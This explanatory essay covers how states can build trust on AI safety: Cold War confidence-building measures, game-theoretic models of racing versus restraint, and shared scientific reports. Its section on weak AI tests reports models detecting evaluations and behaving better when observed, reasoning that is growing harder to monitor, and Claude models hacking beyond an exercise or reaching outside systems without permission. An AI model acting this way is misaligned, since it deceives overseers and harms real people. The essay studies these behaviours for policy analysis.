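# How states build trust and agreement on AI safety when capabilities are uncertain

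## What confidence-building measures are and where they came from

Companies in the United States and China build frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability so far reached. Each government has reason to worry about the other's systems. A model could help someone make a weapon, a military system could misread a crisis, or a developer could lose control of software it does not fully understand. Neither government can see how well the other guards against these risks, and each knows the other might overstate how safe or powerful its systems are. States that build no frontier models have even less information.

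Diplomats faced a version of this problem in the Cold War, when they had to guess what the other side's troops and missiles were about to do. One of their responses was the confidence-building measure (CBM), a usually voluntary step, such as a notification or a hotline, that makes a state's actions and intentions easier for others to understand. Researchers, companies and the United Nations have since worked on CBMs for AI. The US-China incident channel of 2026, through which one government warns the other of a serious AI event, is a similar measure.

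### Trust, consensus and verification

Trust between states is an expectation about behaviour and does not require friendship. A government that trusts another expects it to act in a certain way, for example not to turn a military exercise into an attack, and plans accordingly. Consensus is agreement on facts or rules. States can have either one without the other. Two rivals may agree that AI could help terrorists make a virus and still expect each other to skimp on safeguards, while allies who trust each other may disagree about how likely such an attack is. Verification means that outsiders check whether a state is doing what it promised. It lets governments make agreements with less trust than they would otherwise need.

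CBMs commit states to less than most treaties do. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), points out that CBMs do not address the root causes of a conflict and need not limit what a state develops. A state can adopt them alone or with one or more others. Rivals that would never sign a disarmament treaty may therefore accept CBMs. But a state can also apply a voluntary measure selectively, use it to deceive, or drop it when its domestic politics change.

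A promise that is easy to break can still build confidence, partly because other states notice when a routine stops. If a state has announced its large exercises for years, an unannounced one alarms its neighbours, and they will want an explanation. Puscas's *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, the 2024 report that completed the UNIDIR project, describes how governments reacted sternly when others abruptly abandoned long-standing voluntary practices, such as reporting on their own nuclear activities. Although these practices were voluntary, the other participants had come to expect them.

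The same report uses a distinction that a UN expert group on outer space drew in 2013 between CBMs that deal with capabilities and those that deal with behaviour. The group also proposed a test for any measure, which includes asking who should carry it out and who will be able to confirm that they have. The four Cold War cases below dealt mostly with behaviour, and they all differed in who could confirm that the measures had been carried out.

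### The hotline and the rules at sea

The Soviet Union first proposed safeguards against surprise attack in 1954, and for eight years it traded ideas with the United States without result. Part of the trouble was that measures were tied to larger proposals. In 1962, the Soviet government offered better communications between leaders, but only as part of a programme for general disarmament. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, American negotiators proposed a list of measures that the two sides could take up one at a time, including a direct link between the capitals. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Hot Line Agreements*, the two governments signed a memorandum in Geneva on 20 June 1963 to establish the link.

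The agreement required each government only to keep its own end of the link running continuously and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. The link was a telegraph cable with a radio circuit as backup, so the leaders exchanged text and did not speak. Kennedy (1963) called the agreement "a limited but practical step forward".

During the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the United States used the hotline so that Moscow would not misunderstand American fleet movements in the Mediterranean, and it was used again in the war of 1973. The two governments agreed to modernise it in 1971, 1984 and 1988, which suggests that both valued it, though nobody can show that a war would have followed without it. A hotline cannot make a message true or make anyone answer. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in the workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, recall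 that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Among the explanations they collected is that Chinese officers see such channels as a disadvantage, and that the first impulse in their system is to avoid blame for a mistake.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 went further, because it set rules for how crews should behave. In the late 1960s American and Soviet ships had bumped each other, and aircraft and ships of both sides had made threatening runs. The United States proposed talks in 1968 and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. According to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions to negotiate the agreement, because they kept the discussion practical and away from political attention.

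According to FAS's summary, the agreement bars crews from simulating attacks on the other side's ships, launching objects towards them or shining lights on their bridges. Ships conducting surveillance must keep a safe distance. Each side generally gives three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. The two sides report incidents through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and delegations meet every year to review how the rules are working. The agreement does not affect the size or weapons of either fleet.

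Most accounts consider the 1972 agreement a success. According to FAS, US Navy secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that such encounters had become far rarer than in the years before it. Lehman ran one of the two navies, so he was not a neutral witness, but other governments evidently liked the model. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists eleven more NATO members that signed similar agreements with Moscow. Incidents still occurred, and Bogart (2018), in *Book Review Incidents at Sea*, notes that a history of the subject lists over 300 reportable ones since 1972. That figure is a poor measure of how well Moscow and Washington kept their rules, because it includes encounters with the Chinese navy, which was not a party to the agreement.

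Both navies could observe compliance with the sea agreement directly, every day, without admitting inspectors, because a captain can see whether the other ship is keeping its distance.

### Notices and inspections in Europe

On land, the worry was that a large exercise looks much like preparation for an invasion until the troops cross the border. In the *Helsinki Final Act* (1975), the 35 states of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), including the United States, the Soviet Union and nearly all of Europe, agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days in advance. Each announcement would give the purpose, area and expected dates of the manoeuvre, and the numbers and types of forces involved.

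The commitment was not legally binding and rested, in the words of the text, "upon a voluntary basis". States could choose whether to invite observers, how many to invite and under what conditions. A country whose territory extended beyond Europe had to announce only manoeuvres within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers, which excluded most of the Soviet Union.

NATO members began to comply quickly. A British minister told Parliament in January 1976 that they had already announced seven exercises, including every one above the threshold (Hansard, 1976). Wolfgang Richter, a retired German colonel who wrote a history of these measures for the OSCE, the CSCE's successor, judges that states applied them only in a limited and selective way while relations worsened over Afghanistan, Poland and new missiles in Europe. He counts 72 large manoeuvres announced between 1975 and 1986, of which observers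 attended 47, under narrow restrictions. States also announced 53 smaller exercises, and observers attended 19. These totals leave out any exercises that states did not announce, and the Helsinki agreement gave no state the right to inspect for them.

The Stockholm Document of 1986 supplied that right. The conference opened in January 1984, and the delegations spent the first eighteen months arguing about its purpose. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted declarations of good intent, while NATO wanted concrete measures. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), a substantive result looked achievable only in late summer 1986, when the Soviet Union signalled that it would accept inspection on its own soil.

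The new rules tightened every part of the old ones. States had to give 42 days' notice of exercises, and the threshold for giving notice fell to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks. The host had to invite observers from all the other states to any exercise with at least 17,000 troops. Every November, each state sent the others a calendar of its exercises for the following year, and it could not hold an exercise with more than 40,000 troops unless the calendar had listed it. States had to announce exercises with more than 75,000 troops two years ahead. The rules now covered all of Europe as far east as the Urals.

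A state that doubted another's compliance could request an inspection by naming an area and giving its reasons. The other state had to agree within 24 hours, and a dispute over the reasons could not delay the visit. A team of up to four people could enter the country within 36 hours of the request, and had 48 hours once there to survey the area from the ground, the air or both. It then sent its report to every participating state. No country had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same state, and every country could keep inspectors out of sensitive sites. These limits matter as much as the right to inspect, because they let a government accept inspection without revealing all its secrets.

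*Accord at Stockholm*, a contemporary article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, concluded that no state could now mass its forces for any purpose without promptly having to account for it and accept inspection. The first mutual observations took place in 1987. Richter calls the results encouraging because observers could confirm that states were complying, and officers from the two blocs met professionally for the first time.

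Over 23 years, governments moved from communication to notification to inspection. A leader using the hotline chooses what to say and when. A notification has to arrive on schedule and contain certain facts, but the state sending it still chooses what to put in it. In an inspection, the other side chooses where to look. Each step reduced a state's control over its own information, and each was harder to agree on than the last.

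How much the measures themselves contributed to this progress is debatable. Richter emphasizes Mikhail Gorbachev's change of Soviet policy and concludes that states could strengthen the early measures only once they shared a general understanding about détente, the relaxation of tensions between the blocs. On that reading, CBMs are as much a result of better relations as a cause. The hotline is evidence against this, since it followed the most dangerous crisis of the period. Together, these cases suggest that frightened rivals will accept measures that require little of them, but will accept intrusive ones only after political relations improve.

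### Carrying the idea over to AI

In August 2023, OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the workshop proceedings by Shoker and colleagues. Participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society discussed foundation models, which are trained on vast amounts of data and can be adapted to many tasks. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models. The proceedings list six confidence-building measures. Shoker and colleagues write that either companies or governments can carry them out, but a company can do more on its own with some measures than with others.

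| Measure | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | A line for clarifying who or what caused an escalation, and for stating red lines | Governments on both sides |
| Incident sharing | Reports of accidents, near misses and unexpected model behaviour | Companies can begin among themselves; a wider scheme may need an international body |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Public documents on a model's intended uses, limits and test results | One company alone |
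| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or embedded signals that identify AI-made material | One company alone for its own products, or one government for its own communications |
| Collaborative red teaming and table-top exercises | Joint attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model; rehearsals of a crisis | At least two companies or governments, or a mixture |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common test material, for example requests that a model should refuse | One company can publish its own; export laws complicate sharing of weapons-related material |

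The measures that a company can take alone are the quickest to start but the hardest for a foreign government to rely on. For example, a company can publish a system card without giving anybody access to the model, which protects its secrets but makes the results hard for outsiders to confirm. Shoker and colleagues add that cards often describe a model before its final safety training, while the public gets the version after it, and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. They recommend backing the cards with joint red teaming. Watermarks are also unreliable, because people can remove them by paraphrasing the text or compressing the image.

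Much of the workshop's optimism rests on distinguishing a model's capabilities, such as knowledge of nuclear physics, from its safeguards, such as refusing to explain how to build a bomb. Companies study the two separately, so in principle rivals could share work on safeguards while keeping advances in capabilities to themselves. Shoker and colleagues point out that companies already publish some of their safety research for this reason. But the two overlap, because a test of how well a model resists requests for help with a weapon may also reveal what the model knows about weapons. American arms-export rules restrict sharing some of that information with foreigners.

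Tests of this kind are called evaluations, and they examine in a structured way what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run them on their own models, and AI safety institutes run them too. These institutes, some of which now use other names, are government bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. An institute gives its own government experts to consult and foreign governments a counterpart with technical staff.

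The measures also depend on dialogue, which diplomats divide into three kinds by who takes part. Official dialogue takes place between governments. Track 1.5 dialogue includes both officials and outsiders, such as academics or company staff, and Track 2 dialogue includes only outsiders. Shoker and colleagues suggest Track 2 for table-top exercises between competitors, since participants can explore a crisis without committing their governments to anything.

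Puscas's 2024 report for UNIDIR, which considers CBMs from the perspective of states, divides them into measures that promote transparency or cooperation and measures to avoid something, which it calls constraints. Stockholm's ceilings on unannounced exercises were constraints. States have seldom agreed to such measures in large multilateral forums, and have done so more often bilaterally or regionally. The report offers ten possible measures for AI in international security. A state could carry out some alone, such as adopting a national AI strategy or funding civilian safety research. Others need partners, such as common definitions of AI safety, talks between militaries, or a code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The code of conduct belongs with the separate effort on military AI.

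In May 2024, delegates from all the UN's regional groups discussed the list behind closed doors and scored each option from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and expected impact. A public commitment to draw up a national AI strategy was the most acceptable option, scoring 3.7 for acceptability and 3.3 for impact. Sharing good practice in testing and evaluation and holding Track 2 exchanges between scientists each scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Agreeing on principles for particular high-risk uses of AI scored highest for impact, at 3.6, but 3.2 for acceptability. A new UN expert group on CBMs for AI ranked last, with 2.5 for acceptability and 2.7 for impact.

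Puscas warns that these scores only illustrate the views of the states that took part, and the differences between the scores are mostly small. The ordering still resembles the pattern at Helsinki. Delegates most readily accepted measures that a state carries out at home and describes in its own words. They were warier of new institutions, partly because small delegations cannot staff them. None of the ten options would let one state inspect another's AI. Participants in the 2023 workshop had also been cautious, thinking that intrusive monitoring might not be politically feasible in the near term.

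States also disagree about what CBMs are for. Puscas reports that in UN talks on autonomous weapons, a number of governments insisted that CBMs must not replace a binding treaty, while others regard them as a worthwhile goal in themselves.

The closest warning for AI may come from the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have long exchanged forms describing their laboratories, defence research and disease outbreaks. According to Puscas, states have submitted few of these forms, and inconsistently, mainly for lack of will, though some also lack trained staff. Even a government that means to be honest can submit a wrong form, for instance because two of its agencies failed to coordinate. Critics have also complained that the questions risk falling behind the science. All of these problems could arise with reports on AI. Shoker and colleagues add that officials may not know what the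 AI systems inside their own borders can do, unlike generals who could count their tanks before an exercise, and so may have little to report.

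## Why uncertainty about AI capabilities makes trust difficult

A government must decide whether to hold back even when it is unsure what its own AI can do and less sure about a rival's. Political scientists have studied similar decisions for decades, mostly about weapons. They use models to explain why two governments that would both prefer restraint may race anyway, and how good each government's information about the other must be before it can safely stop.

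### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave the standard account of the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe, and they respond in kind. A householder can bar the windows without alarming the neighbors, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain once needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but any navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever the British intended.

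Jervis begins with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, yet each will leave if he suspects that another is about to. Voicing that suspicion makes matters worse, because it gives the others reason to doubt him. Trust alone would solve the problem in a stag hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, because there each player does best by defecting whatever the other does.

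Governments can misjudge the dilemma in either direction. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told a Senate hearing that any country that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical saying that the guilty flee when nobody pursues them. Acheson assumed others could see the treaty was defensive, so he took any objection as proof of bad intentions. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. Partly because of their views about how the First World War had started, they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy.

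According to Jervis, the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and when defence is easier than attack. AI makes the first condition hard to meet, because a model that finds flaws in software helps both the engineer who repairs them and the attacker who exploits them. Governments can only guess whether the second condition holds. If attack is easier, a state cannot wait for clear evidence of what the other side is building, so a government that merely fears attack is easier will be tempted to act early.

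### An illustrative example

Suppose two states each choose between restraining their most dangerous AI work and racing ahead with it. The figures below, invented for illustration, show how much each outcome is worth to one state. The same figures apply to the other state.

| | The other state restrains | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| This state restrains | 3 | −2 |
| This state races | 2 | 0 |

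Two states deciding whether to race or hold back on AI are in a stag hunt. Each does best if both hold back. Racing alone brings an advantage, but it is worth less than shared safety. A state does worst if it holds back while the other races.

Let *p* be the probability that the other state shows restraint. Restraint is then worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, while racing is worth 2*p*. Restraint is better only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it wants mutual restraint and believes the rival probably does too. If the rival reasons the same way, both end up with 0 instead of 3.

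The threshold depends on the stakes. If the loss from holding back alone were 1 instead of 2, a state could justify restraint with a belief of just over one-half that the other would also hold back. Jervis considers the fear of being exploited the strongest force behind the dilemma, and describes how it divided American officials over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters thought one would almost certainly be catastrophic, and on that assumption almost no level of trust would have been high enough to justify waiting.

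The government can now test its rival. It starts with a 50% belief that the rival is restrained, and it knows that a restrained state passes the test 90% of the time. If racing states pass 60% of the time, then among 200 rivals, half restrained and half racing, 90 restrained states and 60 racing ones will pass. A rival that passes is therefore 60% likely to be restrained (90 of 150). At that probability, restraint is worth 1.0 and racing 1.2, so the government races despite the good result.

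With a better test, which racing states pass only 30% of the time, 90 restrained states and 30 racing ones pass. A pass now raises the belief that the rival is restrained to 75%. Restraint is then worth 1.75 and racing 1.5, so the better test makes cooperation the rational choice even though the rival's conduct is the same.

If a government cannot tell whether it has the weak test or the better one, and thinks each equally likely, it must assume that racing states pass 45% of the time, the average of the two. A pass then leaves it two-thirds confident that the other state is not racing. This is the break-even point, where neither choice is better than the other. Doubt about a test's quality can therefore undo most of the test's benefit.

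Repeating the weak test may help. Two passes would raise the belief to 69%, just above the threshold, but only if the errors are independent. If a racing state passes both times for the same reason, such as a model that can detect that kind of test, the second pass adds very little evidence.

### Signals that cost something

States also learn about each other from how they act. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) models how a state that wants to cooperate can prove it with costly signals, which are steps that would hurt it if the other side took advantage. A state that plans to cheat can make promises as easily as an honest one. Concessions are more informative than promises, provided that trustworthy states will take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy ones will. That condition is Kydd's central result. A useful concession is large enough that a state planning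 to cheat won't make it, but small enough that an honest state will.

Kydd applies the theory to Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by half a million troops without waiting for NATO to do the same. A government preparing an attack would have been much less likely to give up those troops. As with the test, a costly signal persuades to the extent that racing states seldom send it. Laboratory experiments reported in *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* strongly supported the direction of the effects Kydd's model predicts.

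Uncertainty about AI capabilities makes it harder for a state to show restraint by giving up an advantage. NATO could watch Soviet tank divisions leave, but if a government announces that its developers have delayed a powerful model, a rival cannot easily tell whether they gave up an advantage or the model was not ready. To judge that, the rival needs to know roughly what the model can do.

Jervis's other remedy is to divide one large bargain into many small ones, so that each side risks little at a time and can check whether the other has kept its word before going on. Most confidence-building measures work this way. But the method depends on each side being able to see what the other did at each step.

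### What makes tests of AI weak

In the example, the government had estimates of how often a racing state would pass. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI evaluations, and some evidence from 2026 suggests that their results are becoming harder to interpret.

One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test, which makes the test weaker evidence of how the model behaves in use. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) checks for it when it tests models before release. In December the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which reports that several properties that allow a monitor to catch a misbehaving model are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

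A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. In 96% of runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Testers use this written reasoning to learn why a model acted as it did, but they may be less able to rely on it in future. Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the hardest problems earlier models had solved this way.

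*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can tell when someone is evaluating them, as some Western models can. Washington and Beijing would therefore have similar grounds to doubt each other's test results, as well as their own.

A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way it would elsewhere, so the 96% figure does not show that the results were wrong. There is less evidence on how much suspicion changes behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines what Anthropic published about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's investigators reviewed transcripts of the model's behaviour in audits, using tools that read its internal state. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that awareness of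 a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A foreign government would need those estimates to correct the results for the effect.

Some small experiments have measured the change directly. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found that, in one test, Claude Fable 5.2 took improper shortcuts far less often when told that its behaviour was being measured, while its predecessor hardly changed. The author calls the work very tentative, and chose the setting because the predecessor's results there had been the most telling. Still, the result shows that a model can look better under observation than it otherwise would. In the example, this corresponds to a racing state that passes.

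Safety tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrong.

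Unfair failures matter for trust between states, as do unfair passes. If errors like these cut the pass rate of restrained states from 90% to 50%, even the better test in the example would raise the government's belief to only 62.5%. An unfair failure might also set off an unnecessary race, because the tester would mistake a cautious rival for a reckless one.

Results also depend on scaffolding, the software that developers put around a model to let it plan, use tools and work through many steps. *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the British trade association techUK, notes that scaffolding remains a key factor in advancing what AI can do. For example, models that can search or run code are increasingly useful for parts of biological design. An evaluation therefore shows what a model achieved with certain tools, instructions and effort, and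 someone with better tools or instructions, or who puts in more effort, may get more out of it. Two honest laboratories can reach different results for the same model, which is one reason government institutes have tried testing models together.

Outsiders can test only the models they receive. AISI receives some models before release, but other governments may not even learn who developed them. According to 凤凰网科技, the newest model in the December tests appears only under a code name, and AISI has not disclosed its developer. A state could hide its progress by submitting an older or weaker model, even if the test results for that model were accurate.

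Some risky behaviour comes to light only after a model's release. In July 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had already released, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. The model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues re-created the situation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

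UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened its controls and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For several weeks, one of the main government testers was not running the tests whose results other states might most have wanted.

Developers can be slow to find incidents in their own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into outside systems without permission during tests, because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed the fourth case, from January 2026, and the company didn't discover it until August. It then widened the search to roughly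 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

People who have studied the same evidence may still disagree about what it means. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this kind of test, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or the models' awareness of being tested. These two organisations work together and both published detailed investigations, whereas a rival government would have less access and more reason for suspicion.

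### Reassurance and secrets

States often refuse to let rivals inspect their capabilities more closely, even though this seems a natural response to uncertainty. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why. An arms agreement has to be transparent enough for one side to detect cheating, and secure enough that what the inspectors learn does not give their own government a military advantage. Inspectors who check a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. When no level of inspection meets both requirements, the two sides cannot reach a deal, even if both would be better off with one.

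The authors set this out in a model of two states, one of which may arm while the other watches. Their simplest result concerns a deal without inspectors, in which the watching state relies on its own intelligence. In slightly simplified notation, such a deal can hold if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat. *G* is the arming state's gain from acquiring the weapon, λ is the chance that a secret attempt succeeds in a given period, and *k* is the cost of the attempt. The left side is the deterrent. *S* is the value the deal creates, which the arming state would lose if caught, and τ is the chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded. δ discounts future gains and losses. Better detection makes a deal easier to sustain. Inspections raise τ, but they may also weaken the inspected state in a later conflict.

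Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in three periods that together account for almost 40% of arming in the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections. In their account, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide but believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared German rearmament. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which states could count through espionage. Cold War agreements likewise mostly covered arms that each side could monitor for itself.

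The Iraqi case is relevant to AI because states may also refuse AI inspections for reasons unrelated to cheating. A government that keeps foreigners out of its AI laboratories may be hiding a dangerous programme, or it may be protecting trade secrets and military plans. Its refusal is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Passing an inspection is also weak evidence of restraint if states racing to develop AI often pass.

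The trade-off between inspection and security looks worse for software than for tanks in one respect, because an inspector with direct access to an AI model could copy it. A model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Inspectors can instead query the model through a connection that the developer controls, which protects the weights, but then they have to trust the developer about which model they are querying and whether the developer has a stronger one.

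Civilian uses of AI also make trust difficult. States want to limit military competition without giving up a technology's civilian value, and *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines this dilemma across technologies. The same general-purpose model may write commercial software and help military planners, so an inspector looking for one use would also see much of the other, and both companies and militaries would object.

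Some of the model's assumptions also fit AI poorly. Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone knows at once when a state succeeds in arming, but a company can train a more capable model and keep it secret. If success can stay hidden, states are less deterred from cheating, and a deal depends more on catching the attempt. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring may miss cheating but never raises a false alarm. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that this assumption would be optimistic for safety tests.

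The largest difference between AI and weapons such as tanks is how much a state can prove by being open. Coe and Vaynman argue that arming is not inherently hard to observe, so a state can always demonstrate compliance by granting enough access. This is true of tanks but less true of an AI model's abilities, since Anthropic had full access to its own transcripts and still took until August to find what had happened in January. A government that opened its laboratories might give away secrets and still not convince its visitors.

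The severity of the trade-off depends on what a state has promised. If it promises that no model will be able to help design a weapon, inspectors must measure abilities, with all the problems described above. A promise about the number of chips in a building is closer to a limit on warships, and researchers have proposed technical checks for chip limits that would reveal little else.

### When uncertainty helps

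Uncertainty can also discourage a race. If no government can measure how good its AI is, none can be sure that it would win or stay in control of what it built. Limits agreed while capabilities are uncertain would not obviously favour either side. Once the gap is known, the country in the lead has an advantage to protect, and the other will object to limits that keep it behind.

Jervis gives some support to this view. He writes that even leaders who expect a quick victory tend to hesitate because they know how unpredictable wars are. The danger in 1914 came partly from misplaced confidence, since most decision makers expected a short, cheap war and both sides believed that moving first would give a decisive advantage. Had they known how strongly trenches and machine guns favoured the defender, they would have had much less reason to strike first. On this reading, a government that doubts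 it can win an AI race is safer to deal with than one that is wrongly certain it can.

Uncertainty can encourage restraint by making victory look less attractive, but it can also discourage restraint by making defeat look more frightening, and governments may well feel both effects at once. In the example, suppose doubts about control reduce the expected value of racing alone from 2 to 1. The threshold for restraint falls from two-thirds to one-half, so a pass on the weak test, which gives a belief of 60%, is now enough. But the same uncertainty might instead make a government fear that falling behind would be far worse than it had assumed. If the value of holding back alone falls from −2 to −4 while the value of racing alone stays at 2, the threshold rises to 80%, and even a pass on the better test is not enough.

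Fear of a shared disaster does not guarantee cooperation. Jervis warns that when both sides regard mutual racing as the worst outcome, the contest can become a game of Chicken, in which each tries to convince the other that it will keep racing regardless. The more a government fears the disaster, the more its rival can gain by threatening to keep racing.

The historical evidence for the hopeful view is indirect. In a separate book, Vaynman finds that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings hedge with lightly monitored agreements, while those that expect deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. But these states were unsure how a rival would behave, not who would win a race.

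The argument also requires both sides to be uncertain and each to know that the other is. Developers with unreleased models have test results that their rivals lack, though the results may be flawed. A government that privately believes it is ahead has less reason to accept limits, and a rival that suspects it believes this will wonder why it is offering them.

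## Shared scientific reports on AI risk

A government that suspects a rival of hiding a lead in AI cannot look inside the rival's laboratories, but both can read the same public evidence. Two expert groups now produce AI assessments for governments to share. One writes the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England. The other is a panel that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. Both seek consensus on the facts and leave decisions to governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, chairs the first group and co-chairs the second.

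### The International AI Safety Report

Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, nominated the advisory panel for the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The panel reviews a draft, as do senior scientists, companies and civil society groups, but it gives only technical feedback. A team of more than 30 independent writers decides which comments to adopt, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the text.

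A nominee who objects to a passage therefore has no veto, and the published procedure mentions no vote or dissenting note. Instead, the writers describe the disagreement in the text. For example, they wrote that experts differ widely on how likely AI systems are to escape human control, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington. Readers can't tell from this whether the Chinese or the British nominee was among those who doubted the risk.

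Backing the report commits a government to very little, since the report says it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. China backed it and nominated an adviser, and two scientists from Tsinghua University in Beijing served as senior advisers. The United States commented on drafts but declined to support the final version, as Bengio confirmed. The first edition, in 2025, had named the US Department of Commerce, which did not respond when a journalist asked about the change. The United States may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international efforts in general, as it had from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January.

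The US government did not take part, but American companies still had influence on the text. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft were among the 18 companies that reviewed it. China's government took part, but no Chinese AI developer was among the reviewers.

The February 2026 edition described fast but uneven progress. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could reliably complete some programming jobs that would take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad yet struggled to count the objects in a picture. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, mostly to prepare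 them.

Bengio and his co-authors also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, partly because models could sometimes tell when they were being tested. Twelve companies published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most such measures were voluntary. Bengio and his co-authors thought it plausible that progress through 2030 would slow, continue at its current pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

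### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a year after the UN General Assembly created it. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), without a vote. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *How to make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution count*, members must disclose conflicts of interest and elect co-chairs from developed and developing countries. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

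The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended 40 people for the Independent International Scientific Panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* puts the number of candidates at more than 2,600. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and no other country has more than one.

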